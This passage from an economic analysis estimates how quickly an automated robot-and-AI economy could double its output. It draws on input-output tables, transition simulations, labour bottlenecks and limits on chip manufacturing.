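| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | none | 1.4% |
| Data centres | none | 0.5% |

The growth rate of this economy is therefore a long-run rate, and today's economy would need several years to get there.

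Input-output analysis has one famous success. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting only five years ahead, for an economy with much the same industries. Multiplying the machinery industry's share by 16 is a far larger extrapolation from the input-output tables.

### What free human labour would add

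*The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the workers in its model by adding two industries, one for robot bodies and one for data centres. A $30,000 robot that works nearly every hour of the year does as much as about four people working 2,000 hours each. At $70,000 a year per person, those four people earn $280,000, so the robot costs roughly 10 cents per dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

Replacing a worker takes both a robot and computing, except in office jobs, which need only the computing. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many, and because it can run around the clock, it could replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or about 5 cents per dollar of those workers'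 yearly wages.

Binder revised these costs upwards in May 2026, which lowered the growth rates slightly. The revised results are:

| How intensively plants run | Growth with free labour | Growth with robots and computers | Growth if they cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency, around the clock with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
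| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

The difference between the first two columns is the most direct estimate so far of what free human labour would add to the growth of a machine economy. At present operating hours, having to build robots and computers to replace human workers lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56 per year and lengthens the doubling time by about five weeks, from 1.1 to 1.2 years. Free labour would therefore inflate the growth rate by 9 per cent. If the replacements cost ten times as much, the machine economy would need just over two years to double on its own, and free labour would inflate the growth rate by 85 per cent.

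The effect is small because most of an automated economy's output goes into buildings, machinery and metal, which it needs whether humans or robots do the work.

Free labour alone also cannot explain the rapid growth in humanoid production. An economy with free labour would take 1.1 years to double at present operating hours, while humanoid production doubles in six months. To match that pace, every plant in the economy would have to run without stopping. Humanoid makers can grow this fast because they receive other outside support besides labour.

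### Running the machines at night

Utilisation affects growth more than the cost of robots does. Going from present hours to emergency operation raises the automated economy's growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79 per year, a gain four or five times as large as the loss from the cost of replacing workers. An automated economy running day and night would therefore grow faster than one with free human labour and today's shifts.

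People can also work nights, as they do in wartime, but no country has nearly enough spare workers to staff every plant around the clock. Much of a country's machinery therefore stands idle for most of the week. American construction sites operate about 40 hours a week and mines 46. A shortage of workers thus reduces the output of the machines a country already has.

The emergency figures for factories come from a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce with no limits on hours or shifts. Their answers allow time for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Robots could do some of that work faster than human crews, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that an automated economy would operate between the emergency level and the theoretical maximum.

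Machines that run longer may wear out sooner. In the model, they lose the same share of their value each year regardless of how long they run, which is roughly right for a pipeline but wrong for a drill. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be 0.025 lower at the emergency level and 0.09 lower at the maximum.

### Poorer ores and dwindling oil

As an economy grows, it has to dig deeper and process poorer ore, so its mines and wells need more capital per tonne. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from a growth rate of 0.79 at the emergency level, then multiplies that capital by various amounts and recalculates the rate.

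| Extraction that becomes harder | Twice the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metal supply would barely slow doubling. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again. Miners would have to use ore with 0.37 per cent copper instead of today's 0.5 per cent, and would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain 0.15 per cent copper, and each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much equipment as today. At around 0.1 per cent, copper is held inside the crystals of ordinary rock rather than in separate grains, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times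 as much energy. Before then, most electrical equipment could switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant and only somewhat bulkier for the same current. Iron, the metal a fast-growing economy needs most, would hardly get more expensive to mine.

A few rarer metals would be harder to obtain. Motors that run hot use magnets containing dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths that nobody would need in such amounts. To get one tonne of dysprosium, miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material. Motors can use other magnets, but the common substitute stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

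Oil is the main constraint. The world has burned about 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels burned went into building today's capital stock. Doubling that stock would take another 700 to 1,000 billion, including other uses during the build-up, and reaching five times its present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. At one doubling a year, an economy becomes five times as large in 2.3 years, so an automated economy would have to stop relying on oil almost as soon as it started growing. Gas would last longer, and coal longer still, but burning so much of either would wreck the climate.

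### Waiting for buildings

Materials committed to a factory produce nothing until it opens. In an ordinary economy with 5 per cent interest, a two-year wait adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have multiplied more than fourfold elsewhere in that time.

If an economy would grow at a rate k without delays, and new capital starts work only after a construction lag of τ years, its growth rate satisfies

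λ = k × e^(−λτ).

With a k of 0.79, the growth rate λ is 0.59 when the lag is half a year and 0.37 when it is two years. Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling k to 1.58 raises the growth rate by 65 per cent when the lag is half a year but by only 44 per cent when it is two years.

The model with all industries has separate lags for equipment and buildings. If equipment takes 0.1 years to start work, growth is 0.66 per year with a half-year lag for buildings and 0.48 with a two-year lag. These building lags are averages, about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive just before a building opens. A half-year lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build.

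Delivery times can overstate construction lags. A buyer may wait years for a large transformer, but the manufacturer needs only about three months to build it, and the rest of the wait is a queue. An economy can shorten that queue by building more transformer factories, though it cannot make concrete set much faster.

### What people consume

So far the automated economy has reinvested everything. If its owners want to live on some of the output, it grows more slowly. Economists often model the choice with a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

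growth rate = (λ − ρ)/θ,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Most estimates of θ are between 1 and 2. If θ is 1 and people hardly discount the future, they reinvest nearly everything, and if it is 2 they reinvest about half.

The table adds one effect at a time to the figures from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Mining and drilling need twice as much capital as they do now, and the average lag is one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

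| | Present hours | Full production | Emergency | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With harder mining and drilling | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before consumption, an automated economy would grow at 0.59 to 0.95 per year and double in 9 to 14 months. With consumption, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. At the emergency level, consumption slows growth more than robots, mining and lags combined. The last row fits a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year, which is very high unless people expect a serious risk of catastrophe. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, growth at the emergency level would be 0.38 per year instead of 0.32.

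In a shorter article, Binder states that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This implies a growth rate of about 0.83 a year if all output were reinvested, which is close to the estimates before mining and construction lags. Starting from a rate of 0.59 instead, an economy reinvesting half its output would double in about 28 months, or a little less, because delays reduce growth less when growth is slower.

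Competition could keep consumption low. If two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 per year, the one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. Binder therefore expects rival states and companies to reinvest most of what they make.

### Factories without offices

All these estimates assume the production methods of 2017, which American firms chose when labour was expensive and workers had to be on site. In a further calculation, Binder removes whatever serves only the workers: offices, payroll and personnel departments, and company-paid lunches. Vehicles and factory buildings stay in the model but cost a tenth less, because they no longer need drivers' cabs, locker rooms or car parks. If robot crews build at the fastest pace yet achieved, these changes raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year.

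The saving is large enough to change the estimate of what free human labour is worth. Without construction lags, and with plants running around the clock, an economy with free workers and their offices grows at 0.85 per year, while one with robots and no offices grows at about 1.15. By these figures, adding human workers would slow a machine economy's growth even if they were unpaid. The comparison slightly understates the value of free labour, since labourers on a factory floor need fewer offices than the American workforce has now.

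Binder then considers three more changes:

- AI could run average plants more like the best ones. The best tenth of American plants get at least 50 per cent more from their inputs than the average, but only about a third of that gap seems to come from things AI could supply, such as management and research.
- Builders could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years does nearly all of its work when the economy has become so large that one old machine no longer matters.
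- Industries could use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage.

With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 to 1.41 per year. The change in management is based on measured differences between plants. The estimates of how much cheaper equipment could get come from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which guessed how much of each kind of equipment has to be as solid as it is now.

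### Lessons from 1947

Binder has used American input-output tables, which go back to 1947, to calculate the von Neumann rate with free labour for several of the years since. The rate more than halved over those seven decades. American industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output, so the economy would now take longer to reproduce itself if labour were free.

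Two imaginary plants, one modern and one old, illustrate this. Both use up half their output as inputs and lose 8 per cent of their capital a year. The modern plant, taken from the earlier example, needs 0.6 units of capital and 0.3 units of labour per unit of output. The old plant needs 0.3 units of capital and 0.4 units of labour.

| Who does the work | Growth of the old plant | Growth of the modern plant |
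|---|---|---|
| People supported by the plant | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Robots and computers | 1.31 | 0.70 |
| Robots and computers at ten times the cost | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The two plants grow equally fast when they have human workers to support, so nobody could have told from their growth that the old plant had far more potential. If cheap robots replace the workers, the old plant grows much faster than the other. Most of that difference disappears when robots are expensive, because the old plant needs so many of them.

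Binder also lets the model use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make something similar enough to compare across time, such as electricity or aluminium. Accounting, for example, has changed too much. For heavy industry, the model mostly uses the oldest methods. If the model compares only goods measured in physical units and leaves out the offices, growth is 1.12 per year. With all 97 industries, better management and cheaper equipment, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 per year.

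Binder's central estimate is that an automated economy using only existing or historical methods would grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months. The lower growth rate is much better supported than the higher one, which combines several uncertain changes. These figures don't include a new estimate of resource depletion, and Binder's allowance for consumption would roughly halve the growth rates.

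### Solar panels, reactors and the energy limit

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar farms and reactors need more capital for each unit of energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy that replaces all fuel with electricity, and assumes that an electric motor does the same work with a third of the energy. It calculates growth separately for each technology, as if that technology supplied the whole grid. These growth rates are for emergency operation and exclude construction lags.

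| Source of energy | Growth at 2023 costs | Doubling time | Growth at projected 2035 costs | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.74 | 0.9 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 0.67 | 1.0 year |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 1.4 years | 0.51 | 1.4 years |

Fossil fuels give 0.79 at present costs, or 0.58 if oil and gas need five times as much capital. Solar with storage is slower than both. Four hours of storage would also not power a factory through the night, so a grid that ran on solar alone would need more batteries than the model includes. The 2023 costs are the consistent choice for an economy with frozen technology, since the projected savings depend on years of further engineering.

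Binder has also asked how much faster energy production could become. The energy payback time is the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to build it. No economy can grow at a rate higher than one divided by this time, because its power supply could not keep up. Current solar farms have a payback time of 1 to 1.6 years, depending on the method, which makes electricity the tightest limit on an economy that runs on them.

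Most of the material in a solar panel protects it from 25 years of weather. An economy that doubled every few months would not need panels to last that long. Binder sketches a system of thin panels, cables and batteries designed to last one year, which could generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days while sending power 1,000 kilometres. If we include the factories that make the panels and the time to build them, the power supply could double every 16 days.

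This is an upper limit for one industry, and it depends on a new kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder considers them harder to estimate from physics. If everything else were still made with today's methods, even unlimited free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. Still, the design suggests that the slow solar figures result more from how people build solar farms now than from any physical limit.

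### Prices, averages and missing machines

The tables record dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities, but a change in a product's price that applies to all its buyers does not affect the von Neumann rate. In the economy with only steel and machines, suppose the price of steel rose by half. Each dollar of machines would then contain 75 cents of steel instead of 50, but each dollar of steel would need only 67 cents of machines to produce. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 1.0 per year.

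The value of old equipment is a more serious difficulty. The official figures count a machine at its depreciated value, so one halfway through its life may count as half a machine even if it still produces as much as a new one. Part of the measured depreciation reflects obsolescence, though an outdated lathe can cut as much metal as before. In a fast-growing economy, nearly all the equipment is new and has to be bought at full price. If the 0.6 of capital in the one-industry example would cost 1.0 to buy new, and the machines kept their full output until the end of their lives, growth with free labour would be about 0.5 per year instead of 0.75, and the doubling time would be 1.4 years instead of 0.9.

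Averaging across industries can distort the result in either direction. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation with international tables of only 45 industries, the American rate with free labour falls from 0.61 to 0.54, so coarse tables seem to make growth look slower. But the 398-industry version is less detailed than it appears, because official capital figures cover only about 70 groups of industries and each industry is assigned its group's average. A chip plant is therefore assigned the same capital per dollar of sales as a company that assembles electronic instruments. Binder accepts that such an average could hide a shortage of chip-making capacity.

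The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it counts a Dutch lithography machine as if an American machinery maker could produce it like any other machine. Tables for other rich countries at least show that the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of American industry. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are distorted, the rates with free labour range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder found no reliable tables for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

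Robots good enough to replace every worker don't exist, so their cost and lifespan are guesses. In the one-industry example, robots that lasted a year would lengthen the doubling time only slightly, from 1.0 to 1.06 years, because they are cheap compared with everything else. But if they lasted only a month, the doubling time would be almost five years.

Robots' abilities are harder to assess than their costs. Binder classified the tasks that a self-reproducing economy would need and found that only about a third require movement and dexterity. Half of that manual work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair, where machines have made the least progress. Even in factories, people still do most of the threading of flexible wire bundles through cars and appliances. If robots could not learn a few such tasks, the economy would still need people to do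 them, and nobody could build the system that the von Neumann rate describes. Jones and Tonetti expect such weak links to hold back growth for decades.

Computing needs are more uncertain than robot prices, because estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as the central estimate, each dollar of yearly labour would take $5 of data centres, and the doubling time in the one-industry example would rise from 1.0 to 4.5 years. If it needed a hundredth as much, the doubling time would barely change, because computing is already a small cost. Chip prices per unit of performance have recently halved every 21 months. At that pace, a hundredfold reduction in computing costs would take about twelve years, though more efficient software could shorten that.

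Davidson and Hadshar's estimate agrees with Binder's, but this is weaker support than it looks because both depend on how much capital American industry uses per dollar of output. An error in the official capital figures would affect both in the same way.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these results. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because a von Neumann rate measures how fast a fully automated economy would grow if its owners reinvested its output, not the probability that anyone will build one. Binder similarly argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology more than economics.

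## Simulations: the change from human to automated production

Once robots could replace its workers, an economy that could double every year with the right mix of industries would still need time to reach that rate. The fastest-growing mix contains far more machinery and metal than today's economy produces. Restaurants and clinics can't switch to making lathes, however much investors offer, so the few firms that make machines would first have to make more machines for themselves.

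Suppose a country has 1,000 lathes. Fifty of them make two new lathes each per year, and the other 950 keep supplying consumers. Eight per cent of all lathes wear out each year, and any additional lathes are used to make more lathes.

| Year | All lathes | Lathes that make lathes | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | |
| 1 | 1,020 | 70 | 2% |
| 2 | 1,078 | 128 | 6% |
| 3 | 1,249 | 299 | 16% |
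| 4 | 1,747 | 797 | 40% |
| 5 | 3,201 | 2,251 | 83% |

The first doubling takes more than four years and the second about one, although the lathes never improve. Someone who measured growth in the first year would get 2 per cent and badly underestimate what the lathes could do.

### Binder's simulation of 71 industries

Binder has simulated this change for the whole American economy, using the 2017 tables with 71 industries because finding the best path for 398 would take too long. Each industry starts with its present equipment, which limits how much it can produce. At every moment, an imaginary planner chooses how much of that capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. Expansion can use only the output left after industries have used their inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. Consumption of every product stays at today's level, as do net exports.

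The planner tries to end up with the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing mix. A planner who ultimately wanted shoes would choose nearly the same path. Over a long enough period, the way to get the most shoes is to build machines that make machines, and to switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because it resembles taking a motorway on a long journey even when the destination is far from it.

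Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Construction takes longer, and electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy.

| Energy output reaches | Free labour, present hours | Robots and computers, present hours | Robots and computers, around the clock |
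|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At current working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy is close to the 71-industry model's long-run doubling time of 1.3 years. Free human labour would bring the first doubling forward by only about ten weeks, so the cost of replacing workers matters as little during the change as afterwards.

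Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling by almost two years, but part of that gain can happen only once. According to the Federal Reserve, American utilities use about 73 per cent of their capacity. Using all of it would raise output by up to 37 per cent, nearly half a doubling, without any new power stations. The 2.4-year figure also depends on having enough robots to staff the extra shifts from the start, when hardly any would exist.

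### Delays, saving and scrap

Factories take time to build, and people may want to consume more as the economy grows. Binder combines these two effects for plants that run around the clock. The table gives the time until energy output has doubled once, then the time until it has doubled twice.

| Largest share of output that people invest | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
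| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 years | 4.3 and 6.6 years | 5.8 and 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 years | 5.3 and 8.5 years | 6.7 and over 10 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. A half-year lag is an average over all equipment and buildings, and a quick builder might have a slightly shorter one. The lag slows growth more at the beginning than later, because nothing is under construction when the simulation starts.

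Investing more than about 70 per cent of output would not speed up growth. Service industries such as hairdressing can't produce turbines, so beyond that point growth is limited by how fast machine makers can expand. Even an economy that consumed 80 per cent of its output would double its energy production in under six years if there were no construction lags.

Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would speed up the change very little. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it housing, shops and hospitals. Binder let the planner in the simulation demolish any of it and reuse the components. This saved a few months at most, even when the planner recovered an unrealistically large share of the value. Most of the buildings are in use, and houses can't be turned into industrial equipment such as rolling mills.

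The change could take longer than simulated, because real investors would do worse than a planner who knows the future and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But the economy may have moved a long way towards making machines and chips before full automation arrives, which would shorten the change. Binder mentions both possibilities but hasn't tried to estimate them. The 71 industries are also too broad to reveal a shortage of one component. For example, the simulation includes the precision gears that would limit humanoid production in the machinery industry, so it treats a tractor maker as able to supply them.

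### Robots double faster than the economy

The number of robots in the simulation rises from almost nothing to about 20 million in around four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year if plants run around the clock. Growing from roughly 50,000 humanoids to 20 million would take between eight and nine doublings, or one every five and a half months. Energy output would double only about twice in those four years.

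The robots would therefore multiply at about the pace of today's humanoids, even though a largely automated economy would be building them. Their doubling time would be short at first because there would be so few of them and an enormous economy would be supplying the metal, power and factories. It would later lengthen to about a year, as robot production came to depend on the growth of the rest of the economy. Both today and in the simulation, the robots' doubling time differs from that of the system that produces them.

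### People directed by AI

People would keep working in factories for some time after AI could do office work. Binder expects investors to bid for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods to rise at first, and idle factories to reopen. More people might work in factories during this boom than before it.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought call this stage AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories, and coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project. None of this requires good robots, so it could begin sooner than full automation. Davidson and MacAskill also treat it as the first phase of the industrial explosion.

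Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could make individual workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double output again. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold increase, which they round to about 10. In a version of the essay for an online forum, Forethought estimates that this increase would take a few years.

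The doubling of individual workers' output is based on studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. Davidson and Hadshar use three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times in a similar study. Only about one worker in 740 is that productive, and an average worker with an earpiece would have to match them, including any advantage that comes from strength or practised manual skill. Davidson and Hadshar also cite American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, but the top of that range is only a third above the middle, and pay depends on where people live as well as on how much they produce. AI might find better methods than any worker uses now, which is the main reason to assume a larger gain than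 these figures show.

For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on differences between firms, in which firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They treat nearly all of this difference as something AI could remove, but *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* attributes much of it to location, pricing and measurement errors. AI could plausibly close about a third of the gap between average and top-tenth factories, which would raise output by about 12 per cent. Closing a third of the gap to two standard deviations above the average would raise it by only about 23 per cent, far less than a threefold gain.

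The two estimates also overlap, so multiplying them counts part of the same advantage twice. Some people produce more because their firm is well run, and some firms do well because they hired good people.

Davidson and Hadshar cite no evidence for the last doubling, which would come from office workers taking manual jobs. Roughly as many people would have to move as already do manual work, and they would need tools and machines. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calculates that doubling the workforce with the same capital would raise output by about 50 per cent. The gain could be larger where machines stand idle at night, because the new workers could form a second shift. Construction sites could absorb many more people this way than a steelworks that already runs day and night.

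With factors of 1.4 for workers, 1.2 for organisations and 1.5 for additional people, output would rise about 2.5-fold. This estimate seems too speculative to treat as a forecast, but it is closer to the measured differences than a tenfold rise. Materials also limit output. A well-directed crew may waste less copper, but it can't wire ten times as many buildings unless mines and smelters produce far more of it.

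### A one-time rise that resembles self-reproduction

If AI direction of workers did raise output tenfold over three years, output would double about every 11 months. Binder's automated economy doubles every ten and a half months, before accounting for construction lags. Nobody could distinguish the two from production figures alone during those three years. Three years later, the automated economy would have grown roughly a hundredfold since the start, while the economy with AI-directed workers, back at 2 per cent annual growth, would have grown 10.6-fold.

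The same confusion could arise within the robot industry. Human workers directed by AI might raise robot production tenfold without any robots helping to make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe this as a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

Figures for machines and working hours would help to show whether output is growing because people are better directed or because the economy is reproducing itself. When better-directed people get more out of existing factories, output rises much faster than the stock of machines. In a self-reproducing economy that has settled into its fastest-growing mix, output and the stock of machines grow at the same rate, and hours of human work don't need to rise.

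Part of the productivity gain from AI could remain after robots replace human workers. If AI finds a way to get more output from each lathe, robots can use the same method, and the machines' self-reproduction rate rises permanently. If AI only helps each person produce more, the gain matters little once robots are cheap. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* assumes the gain is split equally between these two effects, because there is no direct evidence on the split.

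### The limit from tasks that need people

Some tasks may still need people after AI and robots have taken over the rest. Windows on Theory, drawing on a model by the economist B. Jones, calculates how much this limits the gain. If machines take over a share X of the work and do it q times as productively as people, total output is multiplied by

1/((1 − X) + X/q).

The result can't exceed 1/(1 − X), however large q becomes. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. Automating all cognitive work, at 30 per cent of the economy, would raise GDP by about 43 per cent. Spread over a decade, that is between 3 and 4 per cent a year, which would be a large change for the United States but far less than a yearly doubling.

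The limit rises as X rises. Windows on Theory considers a very aggressive case in which the share of tasks that need people halves every six months. The limit would then double every six months, and an industry would go from half automated to 97 per cent automated in two years. If AI instead took over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the limit would double about every seven years. Past automation was slower and steadier than the aggressive case.

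Binder replies that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20, which follows from the same formula with X at 0.95. The disagreement is about whether a factor of 20 is a tight limit. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, which would take about six years in Binder's fastest simulation. Binder expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by then.

Both sides assume that people who lose their old tasks move to the ones that remain. If nobody moved, the remaining tasks would have no more workers than before, so output could not grow. If a fraction m of the freed workers moved, output could grow by a factor of 1 + 19m, which is 2.9 if a tenth of them move and 10.5 if half do.

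Retraining would have to speed up along with the economy. One task in 20 occupies about 8 million of America's 165 million workers. If people still had to do those tasks while output doubled every year, the tasks would need about 8 million more workers in the first year and 66 million more in the fourth. That many people might be trained in time to carry boxes, especially with an AI giving instructions, but not to do work that takes years to learn. Training for American chip-plant technicians takes eight to ten weeks for entry-level jobs and two years for a full qualification.

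The freed workers may also live in the wrong place. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity*, the skilled trades that build chip plants typically cost four or five times as much per hour in the United States as in Asia. Builders in America and Europe have also had little recent practice with such plants, which slows projects. Such a large gap in labour costs could not last if workers moved easily to where they were most valuable. A factor of 20 is therefore an upper limit that an economy would reach only if its freed workers could learn the missing tasks and move to where the work is.

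### Can part of the economy grow alone?

Another reply to the 1/(1 − X) limit is that industries don't all have to grow together. An economy that makes ten times as many machines doesn't need ten times as many lawsuits or hospital visits. Mines, metalworks, power stations and machine makers buy mostly from one another, so they could form a nearly self-contained core that grows while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Britain's escape from dependence on land, the subject of *Explosive growth from substitution*, is a historical parallel.

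This is compatible with a low limit on GDP. Suppose the core makes up 20 per cent of the economy and its output grows 20-fold while nothing else grows. The formula above then gives a rise in total output of only 23 per cent, because people want haircuts and medical care as well as steel. Living standards would improve modestly even though the production of robots or weapons would grow explosively. Binder measures physical output for this reason.

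A small core can also recruit workers from outside. If it employs 10 per cent of the workforce and automates 19 tasks in 20, its own staff are enough for a 20-fold expansion. If it attracts another 30 per cent of the workforce, the limit rises to 80-fold. Today's humanoid makers can grow quickly because they have the same kind of outside support, which eventually runs out in both cases.

The difficulty is that the core would have to contain many industries. Almost every product depends, within a few steps of its supply chain, on steel, concrete and copper wire, and the industries that make those need trucks, pumps, chemicals and electronics. A core that made all of this at competitive prices might have to be as large as the economy of a big country. It could still be much smaller than the world economy, because most factories today make consumer goods, which the core would not have to produce.

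Binder's simulation partly tests these connections. In it, the growing industries share power stations, steel and builders with everyone else, and consumers keep their present supply. This delays the first doubling by several years but doesn't stop growth, because the core can build more power stations. A shared input would set a lasting limit only if the core could not make more of it, and advanced chips are the most likely input of this kind.

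### Chips as the hard case

A plant for advanced chips costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. The engineer estimates that if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, production capacity for advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18 per cent a year over the next two to three years, instead of the expected 14 per cent. Its doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four. Capable humanoid robots would hardly change the result.

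Lithography machines are one reason. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that prints the finest circuits, and by the engineer's count it makes about 65 a year. Each costs around $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. Chip makers also have to learn how to get a high yield. Thousands of process steps affect one another in ways nobody can fully simulate, so engineers run wafers through the plant, study the defects and try again. One run can take months, and reaching a high yield has historically taken one to two years. AI could analyse the results of each run faster but could not shorten the run itself.

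Because the plants are already so automated, the engineer expects robots to add little inside them and thinks training more technicians would be quicker than building robots to replace them.

These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they are weaker evidence about later years. The engineer describes the 20 to 30 per cent acceleration as a guess, and it covers a period in which the number of new plants depends mostly on machines already on order. The robots in the essay repair chip plants, but they don't build new factories for ASML and its suppliers. Although each machine takes nine months to assemble, ASML could assemble 1,000 at once if it had enough halls, lenses and skilled workers. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

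Readers raised the same problem with Binder's first set of growth calculations. One thought advanced chips might well be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, though they probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long delivery times by building more capacity in advance. The reader objected that this depends on whether spending more money can quickly expand such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder had not examined the question in detail.

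In later calculations, Binder includes a 90-day production time for advanced wafers and extra time to get new chip plants working, and assumes that AI cuts both to about a third. The Samsung engineer would probably dispute that reduction. The resulting growth rate for the whole economy is close to the one with simpler delays, but this is inconclusive because the tables still give chip plants the average capital needs of a broad electronics industry. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on new plant and equipment, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). The same article describes Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. An economy that kept making today's chips could avoid that increase, but it would have to do without better ones.

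The chip industry's history is a reason not to assume that feedback leads to explosive growth. Chip makers have used better computers to design and make better chips for decades, and *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the industry outgrew the world economy without its growth rate continuing to rise. But people ran the plants, built the equipment and did most of the engineering throughout, so this is evidence only about a partly automated feedback loop.

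How soon chips would run short depends on how much computing a robot needs. If one robot needs 10^15 operations per second, an H100 chip can control nearly four, and 20 million robots would need about 5 million H100-equivalents. In that case, chips would not hold back the first few years of the robot boom, since Google's chip shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, 20 million robots would need more than 500 million H100-equivalents, and chips would limit the boom almost from the start.

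AI companies could also take over wafers used for phones and personal computers, which would allow about three doublings before production depended on new plants. That fits the reader's guess that problems would begin after several doublings. If advanced chip production could then grow by only 18 per cent a year, and each robot still needed the same amount of computing, the number of robots could not keep growing faster than 18 per cent a year, even if a robot factory could copy every other part of itself in a year.
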